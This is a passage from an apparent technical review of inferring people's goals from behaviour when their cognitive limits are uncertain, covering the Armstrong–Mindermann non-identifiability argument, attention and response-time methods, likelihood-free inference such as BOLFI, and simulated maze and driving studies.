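Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the pair most people would call reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record how strong each human bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about which choices are irrational, and the same person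 may change her mind after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that naming one reasonable pair takes a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

This part of the argument is open to doubt. The reasonable pair may be long, but so is any other program that reproduces a human life, and the shortest one might work by way of the person's real goals. Similarly, someone could describe the history of the universe with initial conditions that already list every event and laws that do nothing, yet physicists trust simplicity to lead them to better laws. A defender can answer that many uses of physics need only the right predictions, however the physicist divides laws from initial conditions. An observer who wants to help Janice needs to separate her goal from her planner correctly, because the machine should serve the goal and correct for the planner.

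Even if the reasonable pair of planner and goal is the shortest, it has a rival of nearly the same length. The rival reverses the right goal R, so that everything Janice wants counts against her, and reverses the right planner p, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives. The two reversals add only a few symbols and cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. A strict simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so if the reversed pair were ten bits longer, the prior would still favour the right pair by about 1,000 to one. But the right pair is not guaranteed to be the shorter one, because an instruction to pick the lowest score is as short as an instruction to pick the highest. A detail of the programming language could therefore determine whether we infer that Janice wants tea or wants to avoid it.

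Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity and find that they fail too. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the goal or only the planner doesn't exclude them either, because one half of each pair is trivial. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex also fails, because an observer could use the indifferent planner for some situations and, for the rest, a goal that rewards Janice for each action she takes.

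### What a theory of limits rules out

Computational rationality could supply the missing prior over planners, P(p). It gives zero probability to any planner that doesn't make the best use of a mind with human limits. This excludes the perverse planner, and so the pair in which Janice hates everything she does. It also excludes the reversed version of the right pair.

The assumption that a person makes the best use of her limited mind also rules out the indifferent planner, which does the same thing whatever its goal, because such a person will generally do different things for different goals. The exception is when the bound is so tight that the mind can run only one program. That program is then the best one for every goal, so an observer learns nothing about the goal from watching it run.

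If nothing matters to Janice, every policy is optimal, so any behaviour is compatible with her being a bounded optimiser with no goal. In practice, the rule for choosing between equally good actions excludes this explanation. If someone who wants nothing picks at random between tea and one equally likely alternative each morning, the chance that they take tea ten mornings running is 1 in 1,024.

Computational rationality does not exclude a goal that gives Janice one point for each action she actually takes. No program can earn more than one point per action, and the program her mind already runs earns one every time, so her behaviour is optimal for this goal whatever her cognitive limits are. The optimal program problem explicitly allows such a goal, since its utility function may score whole histories of observations and actions. Allowing for random variation in her choices doesn't exclude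 such goals either. If Janice takes tea on 90 per cent of mornings, a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 that scores tea at ln 0.9 and coffee at ln 0.1 will do the same.

A theory of cognitive limits therefore needs to be combined with a restriction on goals. For Janice, the observer might allow only goals made of three numbers, which are the value of a cup of tea, the value of a cup of coffee and how much she dislikes climbing a metre. The same three numbers have to explain her choices for every arrangement of the jars. The goal that rewards each action separately has its own entry for each arrangement, so an observer who has seen her with ten arrangements can't use it to predict her choice in an eleventh. The observer in the proof has seen every arrangement, so the per-action goal always fits the behaviour and only an outright restriction on goals can exclude it.

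Such a restriction can also remove real goals. Someone who says a prayer each morning, keeps a promise or dances may value the action itself rather than its results. An observer who allows only goals about outcomes will have to invent an outcome to explain the action. A list of permitted features also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the example of the walker who took the scenic route, a stronger liking for the scenery and a smaller error in judging distance could still explain the same choice as a weaker liking and a larger error.

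### Evolution's goals and the experimenter's goals

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves considered computational rationality as a source of priors on planners. They describe it as a way to reinterpret apparently irrational behaviour as the best use of limited computation in some range of ancestral environments. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

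Modellers have since partly answered the doubt about practice by building computationally rational models of particular tasks, but they are still far from building a planner for a whole human life.

The doubt about evolution doesn't follow from Lewis and colleagues' definition, which treats the utility function as a separate input. In the experiment with tones and patterns, the utility function was the points scheme, which has nothing to do with having descendants. A modeller can also accept that human memory evolved because it aided reproduction, and then ask how a person would best use that memory for her own goals.

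The doubt is serious where evolution supplied the strategy as well as the brain that carries it out. Suppose Janice inherited her caution on ladders from ancestors for whom a broken leg was often fatal. She may be more careful than her present wishes justify. An observer who assumes that her caution is the best policy for her own goal will then overestimate how much she dislikes climbing. This error is less likely with strategies that people learn by practice, guided by results they care about. An observer would need to know whether a strategy was inherited or learned, and behaviour alone may not show this.

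Psychologists make a different assumption about goals when they measure the bounds, for example by taking a participant's speed in a tapping experiment as the limit of her ability. The theorem still applies in the laboratory, so her tapping fits any goal under some planner. The experimenter gets a single answer by assuming that she has adopted the goal in the instructions. Suppose she could tap every 0.4 seconds but finds 0.5 more comfortable. The experimenter will record 0.5 seconds as her limit, and an observer who relies on that limit will conclude that she is in a hurry when she later reaches for a doorbell at the same comfortable speed.

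Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, when those beliefs can't come from observation alone. They think people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants. Measuring people's cognitive limits also requires a normative assumption, that participants try to do what the experimenter asks, so the theorem still applies when the limits are measured.

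These experiments make the assumption smaller and easier to examine, because it concerns only a short, simple task that someone has agreed to do. The experimenter can double the pay for speed and see whether she taps faster. If she doesn't, 0.5 seconds looks more like a limit, although she may just not care about the money. Some bounds can be checked against anatomy, which doesn't depend on anybody's goal. For example, the spacing of light-sensitive cells in the eye limits how much detail a person could see however hard she tried. No comparable measurement exists for how many moves ahead she could plan.

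### Data that reveal more than choices

The theorem assumes that the observer knows only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing more would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer who could inspect the steps of Alice's reasoning, and knew what they meant, might see whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour.

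Economists have worked on a related problem without directly observing what people think. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016), a review, starts from the observation that ordinary choice data don't separate what people value from what they perceive. If a commuter takes an umbrella on 55 mornings out of 100, she may hate getting wet, or she may not have looked at the sky.

It helps to record the weather as well. Suppose that 50 of the mornings were wet and 50 dry, and that she took her umbrella on 40 of the wet ones and 15 of the dry ones. Let the nuisance of carrying it be 1 and the misery of getting wet be L. On the 55 mornings when she took it, the nuisance came to 55, and without it the misery would have come to 40L. If she makes the best use of whatever she noticed, 40L must be at least 55, so L is at least about 1.4. On the other 45 mornings, she got wet ten times and avoided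 45 units of nuisance, so 10L can't be more than 45, and L is at most 4.5. The observer can narrow her goal to this range without knowing what she looked at or how carefully.

Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, turn reasoning of this kind into a general test. They characterise every pattern of mistakes that could come from someone who weighs the cost of gathering information against its benefits. The test requires that people make good use of what they learn, as in the umbrella example, and that they direct their attention where it gains them most. Suppose a participant must say whether a screen shows more red dots or more blue ones. For 10 pence per correct answer she is right 70 per cent of the time, and for 20 pence she is right 80 per cent of the time. The extra attention would have earned her an average of 1 penny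 per screen at the lower rate, where she didn't make the effort, and it earned her 2 pence at the higher rate, where she did. So the extra effort costs her the equivalent of between 1 and 2 pence per screen. If she had been less accurate at the higher rate, no cost of attention could have explained her behaviour.

The test can therefore fail, unlike an explanation in which any bound can be assumed as needed. Researchers have since applied it to comments on YouTube. But calculating the cost of attention this way requires assuming that the participant wants money. The umbrella calculation goes the other way, from attention to goals, and assumes that the commuter correctly judges the chance of rain from what she has seen. If she is too pessimistic about the weather, the range for L will be too high.

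An observer who can change which options are on offer can sometimes infer attention from choices alone. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, show how to deduce both what a person prefers and which options she noticed. Suppose a café sells tea, coffee and cocoa, and a customer orders tea. The next day coffee is off the menu and she orders cocoa. If she hadn't noticed the coffee on the first day, removing it should not have changed her order. So she had noticed it, and since she ordered tea anyway, she prefers tea to coffee. The inference relies on the assumption that removing a drink she hadn't noticed doesn't change which other drinks she notices.

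Response times are another kind of evidence. Suppose that with both jars in easy reach Janice takes tea on 60 mornings out of 100, and that the strength of her preference varies from day to day. Her choices show which drink she preferred each morning, but not by how much. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) points out that an analyst can infer nothing about the average preference from such a frequency without further assumptions about how preferences vary. If she favours tea by 1 unit on the 60 mornings and coffee by 5 units on the other 40, she favours coffee by 1.4 units on average.

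People usually decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. If Janice's speed depends only on the strength of her preference, the choices she makes within one second are those where that strength exceeded some level, and the choices she makes within two seconds are those where it exceeded a lower level. An observer can therefore learn about the whole spread of her preferences from her decision times, not just the point where they change sign. The scale remains unknown unless the observer knows exactly how speed depends on strength.

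Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that a simple condition on response times is enough to reveal a preference, without any assumption about the distribution of the noise. The condition for inferring that Janice prefers tea is that, within every time limit, she has chosen tea at least as often as coffee. Suppose she makes 30 of her tea choices and 10 of her coffee choices within one second, and the remaining 30 of each at three seconds. Tea is ahead at both points, so for any strength of preference, she favours tea that strongly on at least as many mornings as coffee, and her average preference must be for tea. If instead all 40 coffee choices take one second and all 60 tea choices take three, coffee leads at one second but tea leads by three. The condition then fails for both drinks, and the data don't settle which she prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report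 that standard models of choice in economics and psychology generate data that satisfy the condition.

This removes one assumption about the planner but keeps others. Someone who always chose the option she wanted least, and chose fastest when she wanted one option much more than the other, would make the same choices in the same times as an ordinary chooser with the opposite goal. The method also cannot detect a steady bias. If 200 metres always feels like 500 to a walker, she will refuse the detour quickly, and an observer will infer from her speed that she cares little for the scenery.

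### When limits make behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person's goal can be harder to infer than a less rational person's. They measure informativeness by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the policy reduces the observer's uncertainty about the goal. In one family of problems, a perfectly rational person's policy carries no information about the goal, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy identifies it exactly.

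Suppose tea is worth 1, 2 or 3 units more to Janice than coffee, and an observer wants to know which. If she is perfectly rational, she takes tea every time in all three cases. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she takes it on 73, 88 or 95 per cent of mornings, so the observer can tell the cases apart with a long enough record. Her mistakes are informative because she makes fewer of them when the difference in value is larger.

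Systematic limits can help an observer infer goals for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible goals that differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever her goal, so the observer gained only 0.004 of the 1.386 nats of information needed to identify it. When she planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed led her to overtake the car in front by leaving the road, while with a weaker preference she merged as before. The observer then gained 0.696 nats, about enough to narrow four possible goals to two.

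The same effect appeared in small random environments. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested had a setting at which behaviour was more informative about goals than perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

All these gains depend on the observer having the right model. In the tea example, 88 per cent means a preference of 2 units if β is 1, but only 1 unit if β is 2. Chan and colleagues accept that an observer needs a precise model of irrationality to benefit from it. In one of their proofs, some deterministic planner reveals the goal completely while the rational one reveals nothing, but they concede that this relies on a contrived kind of irrationality that no one would expect to find in people.

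### Small errors in the model of the person

Leaving a cognitive limit out of the model can do more than make the inferred goals less precise. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a captain who can sail to any of three ports. Port A is worth 10 to him, port B 5 and port C 1, while straying into shark-infested water is worth −100. The sea is calm and the ship goes where he steers it, but he is under mental strain and knows he may make mistakes, so he heads for port B by a route that leaves room for error.

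An observer who ignores the strain might list every goal for which the captain's behaviour would be optimal. His real goal won't be on the list, because an unlimited captain with that goal would sail straight to port A, and watching more voyages won't add it. Çelikok and colleagues model the limit as a penalty for departing from a default policy that takes little mental effort. They prove that the corrected list contains all the goals that could have produced the behaviour and no others, though it may still contain several. They add that goals in this setting can take so many forms that an observer has to choose a class of functions to search, which again restricts the goals considered.

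No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how fast the error in the inferred goal grows with the error in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved that a small, unfavourably placed bias in behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goal. They also found conditions under which the error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate identified which departures from the standard models an observer can tolerate, and concluded that even mild misspecification can lead to large errors.

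In the example of Janice's kitchen, a small error in measuring how often she chooses tea can have either a small or a large effect on the inferred preference. Suppose the observer uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If Janice takes tea on 50 per cent of mornings, the inferred difference between the drinks is zero, and at 51 per cent it is only 0.04 units. At 99 per cent the difference is 4.6 units, and at 99.99 per cent it is 9.2, so an error of about one percentage point doubles the estimate. Now suppose that on one morning in a thousand Janice is half asleep and picks up the wrong jar, and that the model doesn't account for this. The estimate can then never rise above about 6.9 units, even if she prefers tea by 50 units or 500.

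A theory of limits that predicts such slips correctly would remove this error, but it would have to be accurate about rare events, which are the hardest to measure. An observer who only needs to know which drink to buy can ignore the error, since all these estimates favour tea. The error matters when the observer must weigh tea against something else, such as Janice's safety on the ladder.

The same formula can fit two different accounts of what someone wants. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey methods for inferring preferences in economics and machine learning, and still list as a basic problem for both fields that many goals can explain the same behaviour. They show that both fields arrived at the choice probabilities given by the Boltzmann rule. Economists usually derive these probabilities by assuming that people choose optimally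 in response to something the analyst can't see. On that reading, if Janice usually drinks tea but takes coffee one morning in ten, she wants coffee that morning. If the Boltzmann rule instead describes her errors, she wanted tea and took coffee by mistake. A helper who made her drinks would have to know which is true, but a record of her choices fits both equally well.

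## Algorithms and tests on simulated people

An observer can estimate how much a walker likes a scenic route with a pocket calculator, because one formula gives the probability that she takes it, given her goal and her error in judging distance. Most tasks have no such formula. To predict how a forgetful person would search a house, a modeller has to work out the best way for someone with that memory to search, and then simulate the search. An observer who doesn't know the person's goal or memory limits has to repeat both steps for every combination of the two.

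### Why the calculation is expensive

In *Inverse Modeling of Complex Interactive Behavior with ABC*, Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016) report the computing time for a fairly small task, finding an item in an eight-item computer menu. For each set of candidate values, a simulated user practised the task 20 million times to learn a strategy, and the calculation took six hours. Testing every combination of ten candidate values for each of four unknown quantities would mean 10,000 sets and take 60,000 hours, or almost seven years, on one processor core.

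The modeller can't save time by training one simulated user and then worsening its memory. The simulated user would keep a strategy suited to a good memory and wouldn't compensate for forgetting, whereas a computationally rational person adapts to their limits.

Once the modeller has the right policy, they still have to compute the likelihood of the observed behaviour to apply Bayes' rule. If they see every action and know what the person believed before each one, they can simply multiply the probabilities of the actions. But if they know only that a search took six minutes, the likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all searches that take six minutes. With five choices at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million searches to check.

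*Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models* (Gutmann and Corander, 2015) describes the general problem of inferring the parameters of a simulator, a program that takes parameter values and random numbers and returns data. Researchers can run the simulator but often can't write down the probability that it returns a particular set of data. The paper's examples include a model of an animal population and one of bacterial infections in day-care centres, where researchers see which children carry which strain on one day but not who infected whom.

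Records of human behaviour are often just as incomplete. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, treat such a record as a summary of the full path of states and actions. They show that an observer can still infer a person's goal from any kind of summary, as long as it can be calculated for any given path. Their algorithms return a probability for every candidate goal, so the observer can see how much uncertainty the missing detail causes.

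### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the likelihood with a comparison between real and simulated data. Suppose a woman's searches for her phone take six minutes on average, and an observer wants to know how quickly she forgets where she has looked. The observer draws a forgetting rate at random from the prior, finds the best policy for someone with that rate, and simulates a set of searches. If the simulated searches average within half a minute of six minutes, the observer keeps the rate, and otherwise discards it. After many repetitions, the distribution of the kept rates approximates the posterior, because rates that often produce averages near six minutes are kept more often.

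A narrower tolerance improves the approximation but discards more simulations. If 2 per cent of candidates survive and the observer wants 500 survivors, they must try 25,000 candidates. At six hours each, this would take 17 years on one core.

The observer must also decide what to compare. Gutmann and Corander point out that an observer who reduces the data to a few summary statistics infers the parameters from those statistics instead of the full data, and may lose relevant information. An average of six minutes fits both someone who forgets where she has looked and someone with a good memory who walks slowly. Counting how often she returned to the same place would make the two easier to tell apart, but that count can't be recovered from the average.

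The measure of difference between real and simulated data is called the *discrepancy*. For the menu task, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used

d = a (m_obs − m_sim)² + b |s_obs − s_sim|

where m is the mean time to finish, s is its standard deviation, and the subscripts mark observed and simulated data. They measured times in milliseconds and set a and b both to one millionth, because they cared most about matching the mean. If the simulated mean and standard deviation are each wrong by 100 milliseconds, the error in the mean adds 0.01 to the discrepancy and the error in the standard deviation adds only 0.0001. With the same weights and times in seconds, the error in the standard deviation would have counted ten times as much as the error in the mean. A modeller can therefore change which explanation looks best through a choice that has nothing to do with the person.

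*Classification and Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2015) calls choosing a discrepancy measure a mainly statistical difficulty, and finding parameter values that make the discrepancy small a mainly computational one. For the first, it proposes training a classifier to tell simulated data from real data. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the simulation is a good match. With this method, the modeller doesn't have to choose weights like a and b by hand.

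### Choosing what to simulate next

To address the computational difficulty, Gutmann and Corander developed BOLFI (Bayesian optimisation for likelihood-free inference), a variant of ABC that uses the results from earlier candidates to choose the next one. Ordinary ABC draws candidates without using those results.

The observer first simulates people with a few widely spaced forgetting rates and measures the discrepancy for each. They then fit a *Gaussian process* to the results. This is a statistical model that draws a smooth curve through the measured points and gives the uncertainty at every other point, which grows with distance from the rates already tried.

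The next candidate should be a rate that might have a very low discrepancy, either because the curve is low there or because the observer hasn't simulated rates near it. A common rule is to subtract the uncertainty from the predicted discrepancy and pick the rate with the lowest result. Suppose the curve predicts a discrepancy of 0.8 minutes at a forgetting rate of 0.4, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and 1.5 minutes at a rate of 0.9, with an uncertainty of 1.2. The rule gives 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the observer simulates someone with a rate of 0.9. If the discrepancy there is 3 minutes, the curve rises at that end and the observer goes back to rates near 0.4.

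When the computing budget runs out, the observer uses the curve to estimate the chance, at each forgetting rate, that a simulation would come within a chosen tolerance of the real data. The observer uses this chance as the likelihood and multiplies it by the prior to get an approximate posterior.

Gutmann and Corander report that BOLFI reduces the number of simulations by several orders of magnitude. For the menu task, Kangasrääsiö and colleagues needed 100 sets of candidate values to estimate one quantity, which took 20 hours on 40 cores. To estimate four, they used 600 sets, which took 37 hours on 100 cores. The full grid of 10,000 sets would have taken about 25 days on the same cores.

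BOLFI saves this time by assuming that a small change in a parameter doesn't change the discrepancy much. The assumption can fail for people who adapt to their limits. As memory gets worse, the best strategy may switch from remembering to guessing because remembering is no longer worth the effort. Behaviour then changes abruptly, and a smooth curve fitted to the discrepancy will be wrong on both sides of the switch.

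### Training on simulated people in advance

BOLFI starts again for each new person, whereas *amortised inference* does most of the computation once, before anyone is observed. The modeller draws thousands of combinations of goal and bound from the prior, simulates a person with each, and trains a neural network to estimate the goal and bound from the simulated behaviour. The network outputs a probability distribution, and training adjusts the network to give high probability to the values used in the simulation.

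To see why this produces a posterior, suppose that 1,000 of the simulated people went back to the same coat three times, and 700 of them had a poor memory. The network gets the best average score by giving a poor memory a probability of 70 per cent whenever it receives this behaviour. By Bayes' rule, this is also roughly the posterior probability, because the modeller drew the simulated people from the prior and generated their behaviour with the forward model.

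After training, the network can process a new person's behaviour in a fraction of a second. If training takes 1,000 hours and BOLFI takes 20 hours per person, amortised inference takes less time in total for more than 50 people. It is also fast enough to update an estimate while someone is still acting.

Each of the thousands of simulated people needs a policy. Modellers often train a single policy network that takes the goal and the cognitive limit as inputs, so that training on one simulated person also improves the policy for similar ones. If the policy network is trained too little, the inference network learns to treat the policy network's errors as evidence of a particular goal or limit.

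Training also builds the prior and the task into the network. If a later experiment shows that most people forget more slowly than the modeller thought, the modeller has to correct the network's output or retrain it. The network will return a goal and a bound, perhaps with high confidence, even for a real person who behaves unlike any of the simulated ones.

### A person whose memories can change

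Zhu and colleagues, whose example of the misplaced phone appeared earlier, tried another remedy for a model of forgetting. In an ordinary POMDP, a person can forget each observation once she has updated her belief, because the belief already contains everything useful in it. Their simulated person instead keeps a list of everything she has seen and done, and the list can change. If h̃ₜ is the list in her memory at time t, then

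h̃ₜ ~ f_θ(h̃ₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here oₜ is what she has just seen, aₜ₋₁ is what she has just done, and ~ means that the new list is drawn at random. The function f_θ adds the new items to the list and may also corrupt old ones. The bound θ sets how often old items are corrupted.

She then forms a belief by applying Bayes' rule to the list as if it were accurate, so her belief is biased whenever the list is wrong. An item from ten steps ago may have changed, so she can't just update her previous belief and has to work through the whole list again each time. She never doubts a particular memory, but her policy is the best one for someone with her forgetting rate, so it includes learned habits, such as looking twice, that protect her from losing one.

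Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-maze, which psychologists use to study working memory. The simulated person starts in a corridor. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and at the top the corridor splits into two arms, one of which ends at a matching object. She sees only the squares immediately around her, and on each step she can move in one of four directions or stay put. She earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) if she reaches the matching object and nothing otherwise. At every step, each of her remembered sightings of the object has a probability θ of being replaced by a default value.

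They trained a separate policy for each of 11 forgetting rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and described four of them in detail:

| Forgetting rate θ | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the correct arm |
| 0.4 | Stays to look at the object several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Leaves, forgets the object before the turn, and goes back to check |
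| 1 | Skips the room and turns left or right at random |

The strategy probably changes because extra looks help less as forgetting becomes more likely. Suppose she has to choose an arm after her latest sighting has had three chances to be forgotten. With θ = 0.4, the chance that she still remembers it is 0.6³, or 22 per cent. If she had also looked on each of the three steps before that sighting, the chance that at least one sighting survives would be 40 per cent, so the extra looks are worth a few steps. With θ = 0.7, the same looks raise the chance only from 2.7 to 3.8 per cent, and she does better to set off and return if she forgets. With θ = 1, she can't keep the memory for even one step, so looking only wastes time.

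### Tracking what someone remembers

An observer sees her actions and surroundings in the maze but not her memory. The exact calculation described earlier quickly becomes impossible, so Zhu and colleagues approximate it with a *nested particle filter*. A particle is one guess, with a weight that shows how plausible it is. The outer particles are guesses at her forgetting rate. Each has its own inner particles, which are guesses at what she now remembers if that rate is correct.

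Suppose the observer considers only two forgetting rates, 0 and 0.7, weights them equally, and imagines four possible memories for each. She has seen the ball and set off for the arms. The observer simulates one more step of forgetting for each imagined memory. All four memories still contain the ball at a rate of 0, but suppose only one does at 0.7. The observer then works out what she would believe in each case and looks up how likely her next action is under her policy.

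She turns round and goes back to the room. If someone who remembers the ball does this 2 per cent of the time and someone who has forgotten it does so 80 per cent of the time, the average probability of this action is 0.02 for the rate of 0 and 0.605 for the rate of 0.7. The observer multiplies the weights by these probabilities and rescales them, which gives the rate of 0.7 a weight of 97 per cent. If that rate is correct, there is now a 99 per cent chance that she has forgotten the ball. The observer has learned about both her memory in general and what she remembers now from the same action.

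The filter's computation grows in proportion to N_θ × N_h × t × |S|, where N_θ is the number of forgetting rates, N_h the number of imagined memories for each rate, t the number of steps and |S| the number of states. For 11 rates, 100 memories, ten steps and ten states, this comes to 110,000, compared with 36 quadrillion for the exact calculation.

These figures exclude the training of the 11 policies, which Zhu and colleagues did in advance. This is manageable for one bound, but if the observer also had to consider 11 levels of eyesight and 20 possible goals, there would be 2,420 policies to train. Some planners avoid part of this computation because a single search to the greatest depth also produces the answer for every smaller depth. Latent inference budgets rely on this property.

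### What the maze study recovered

In the test, Zhu and colleagues gave a simulated person one of the 11 forgetting rates, recorded 100 steps of her behaviour over several runs through the maze, and used the filter to estimate the rate. They repeated this for all 11 rates with five random seeds. After 100 steps, the estimate was off by 0.0087 on average. An observer who ignored her behaviour and always guessed 0.5 would be off by 0.27. Most of the improvement came within 20 to 30 steps, or two or three runs.

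In the extended version of their paper, they varied how randomly the simulated person chose her actions. The filter recovered the forgetting rate well at every level of randomness except the highest, where it took longer and ended with a larger error.

The prior over the forgetting rate was uniform across 11 possible rates, so the useful prior knowledge was all structural. The observer's model specified that the person forgets only sightings of the object, that every sighting is equally likely to be forgotten at each step, and that she acts almost optimally given what she still remembers. It also included the layout and rules of the maze. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the rules of the environment to both the simulated person and the observer, and that their memory model is probably too simple for real people.

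The list of candidates also helped the observer, because the true rate was always one of the 11 on it. A real person's rate rarely would be. If it were 0.45, the nearest candidates would be 0.4 and 0.5, and the observer would have to rely on people with those rates behaving much like that person.

The observer also knew what the person wanted, so the study shows how to recover a bound when the goal is known. Recovering both would be harder. A person with θ = 1 skips the room and picks an arm at random, but so would someone with a perfect memory who doesn't care which object she reaches, since visiting the room would only delay her. If the observer didn't know her goal, it couldn't separate these explanations however many steps it watched. A sign in the corridor showing the correct arm would separate them, because someone who wanted the matching object would follow it even with no memory.

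### An assistant for simulated people

Zhu and colleagues then used the filter to build an assistant for the maze. The assistant has access to the matching object's location but not to the simulated person's memory. At each step it can do nothing, remind her of something she saw earlier, or tell her which way to go. It learned when to do each by reinforcement learning, with a reward for her success, a small penalty for each reminder, and a larger one for each time it tells her where to go.

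The assistant learned to give few hints to people with forgetting rates up to 0.3. It gave many more hints of both kinds to people with rates from 0.4 to 0.8, and tended to remind them just before they had to choose an arm. For people at 0.9 and above, it relied more on telling them where to go, because they would probably forget a reminder at once.

These results depend on how the simulated people react to hints. They believe every reminder, and it restores the lost memory. They follow a direction only when they are uncertain about what to do, as measured by the entropy of the policy, which is high when several actions are about equally likely. Real people may distrust a reminder, resent it, or stop trying to remember because they expect one. Zhu and colleagues also report which hints the assistant gave, but not how much sooner people reached the goal than they would have with an assistant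 that treated everyone alike.

### Drivers who overlook the ice

A limit on attention can also make behaviour look like a preference. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road. A picture with fewer objects takes less effort, but leaving out an important one leads to a bad plan. The value of a picture C in situation s is

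VOR(s, C) = V(s, π_C) − |C|

where V(s, π_C) is how well the driver would really do by following the best plan for that picture, and |C| is the number of objects in it. The driver picks a picture with probability proportional to exp(VOR + H), where H adds a habit of noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. Someone who learned to drive in a warm place might have a habit of ignoring ice.

In a small simulated world, a car moves up a grid towards a goal worth 100 points. Hitting a traffic cone loses 10 points, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty in itself, but a car that drives onto it has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. In one scene, this driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often.

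They then tried to explain the trips with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the behaviour close to optimal. They gave the method the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust two kinds of random error and how much the driver discounted the future. Even the best fit was poor. The fitted driver crossed the first patch but largely avoided the second, moved more erratically than the original, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

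A bonus for crossing ice is a poor substitute for inattention. Suppose an ice patch lies between two cones, and a driver who slips in either direction loses 10 points. An attentive driver expects to lose 4 points by crossing the patch. A bonus of 5 would persuade him to cross, but it would also make him leave his route for any harmless patch he could reach by losing less than 5 points. An inattentive driver crosses ice only when it is in his way.

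In this example, Banerjee and colleagues tested only a few simple bonuses of the kind a modeller might reasonably try. Some other reward could still reproduce these trips, since a goal that rewards each action separately can fit any behaviour.

They also tested whether their own method could recover such habits. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random habits of attention to ice, cones and parked cars, recorded 125 trips by each, and estimated the habits from the trips. The estimates were good for ice and cones but poor for parked cars. This follows from the formula for choosing a picture. If noticing the ice improves a trip by 5 points and adds 1 point of effort, a driver with a habit of −3 towards ice will notice it on 73 per cent of trips and one with a habit of −5 on 27 per cent, so the observer can tell them apart. If noticing a parked car improves a trip by 100 points, drivers with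 habits of −20 and −40 will both notice it practically every time, so the observer can't tell which habit a driver has, even though the model is exactly right.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They hid some of the vehicles from a single network that could already drive, so they didn't have to train a new policy for every picture of the road. This amortises the planning but not the inference, since they still had to search for the habits that best explained each driver. With 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, they could recover three habits about the movement of other vehicles.

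Banerjee and colleagues estimated the habits of simulated drivers, though the other vehicles followed the recorded movements of real traffic. Each simulated driver noticed only one other vehicle, the same one for the whole trip, while real drivers look around. The observer again knew the rewards. Banerjee and colleagues list inferring rewards and attention together, and testing on human behaviour, as future work.

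### Inferring goals along with beliefs or plans

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, infer rewards and beliefs together. Their simulated animal collects food from two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable clue to whether there is any inside. The animal acts almost optimally, but it is wrong about how often food comes and goes. The observer sees 5,000 time steps of its behaviour and alternates between estimating what the animal believed at each moment and adjusting the food rates and action penalties it attributes to the animal, so that the observed actions become more probable. The estimates came close to the true values. The estimated animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real one did, which should make it open the boxes more often, but it also had a higher penalty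 for pressing the button to open them. These errors largely cancelled out. When Wu and colleagues simulated an animal with the estimated values, it chose each action about as often as the original and waited about as long between button presses. They expect more data to reduce the errors.

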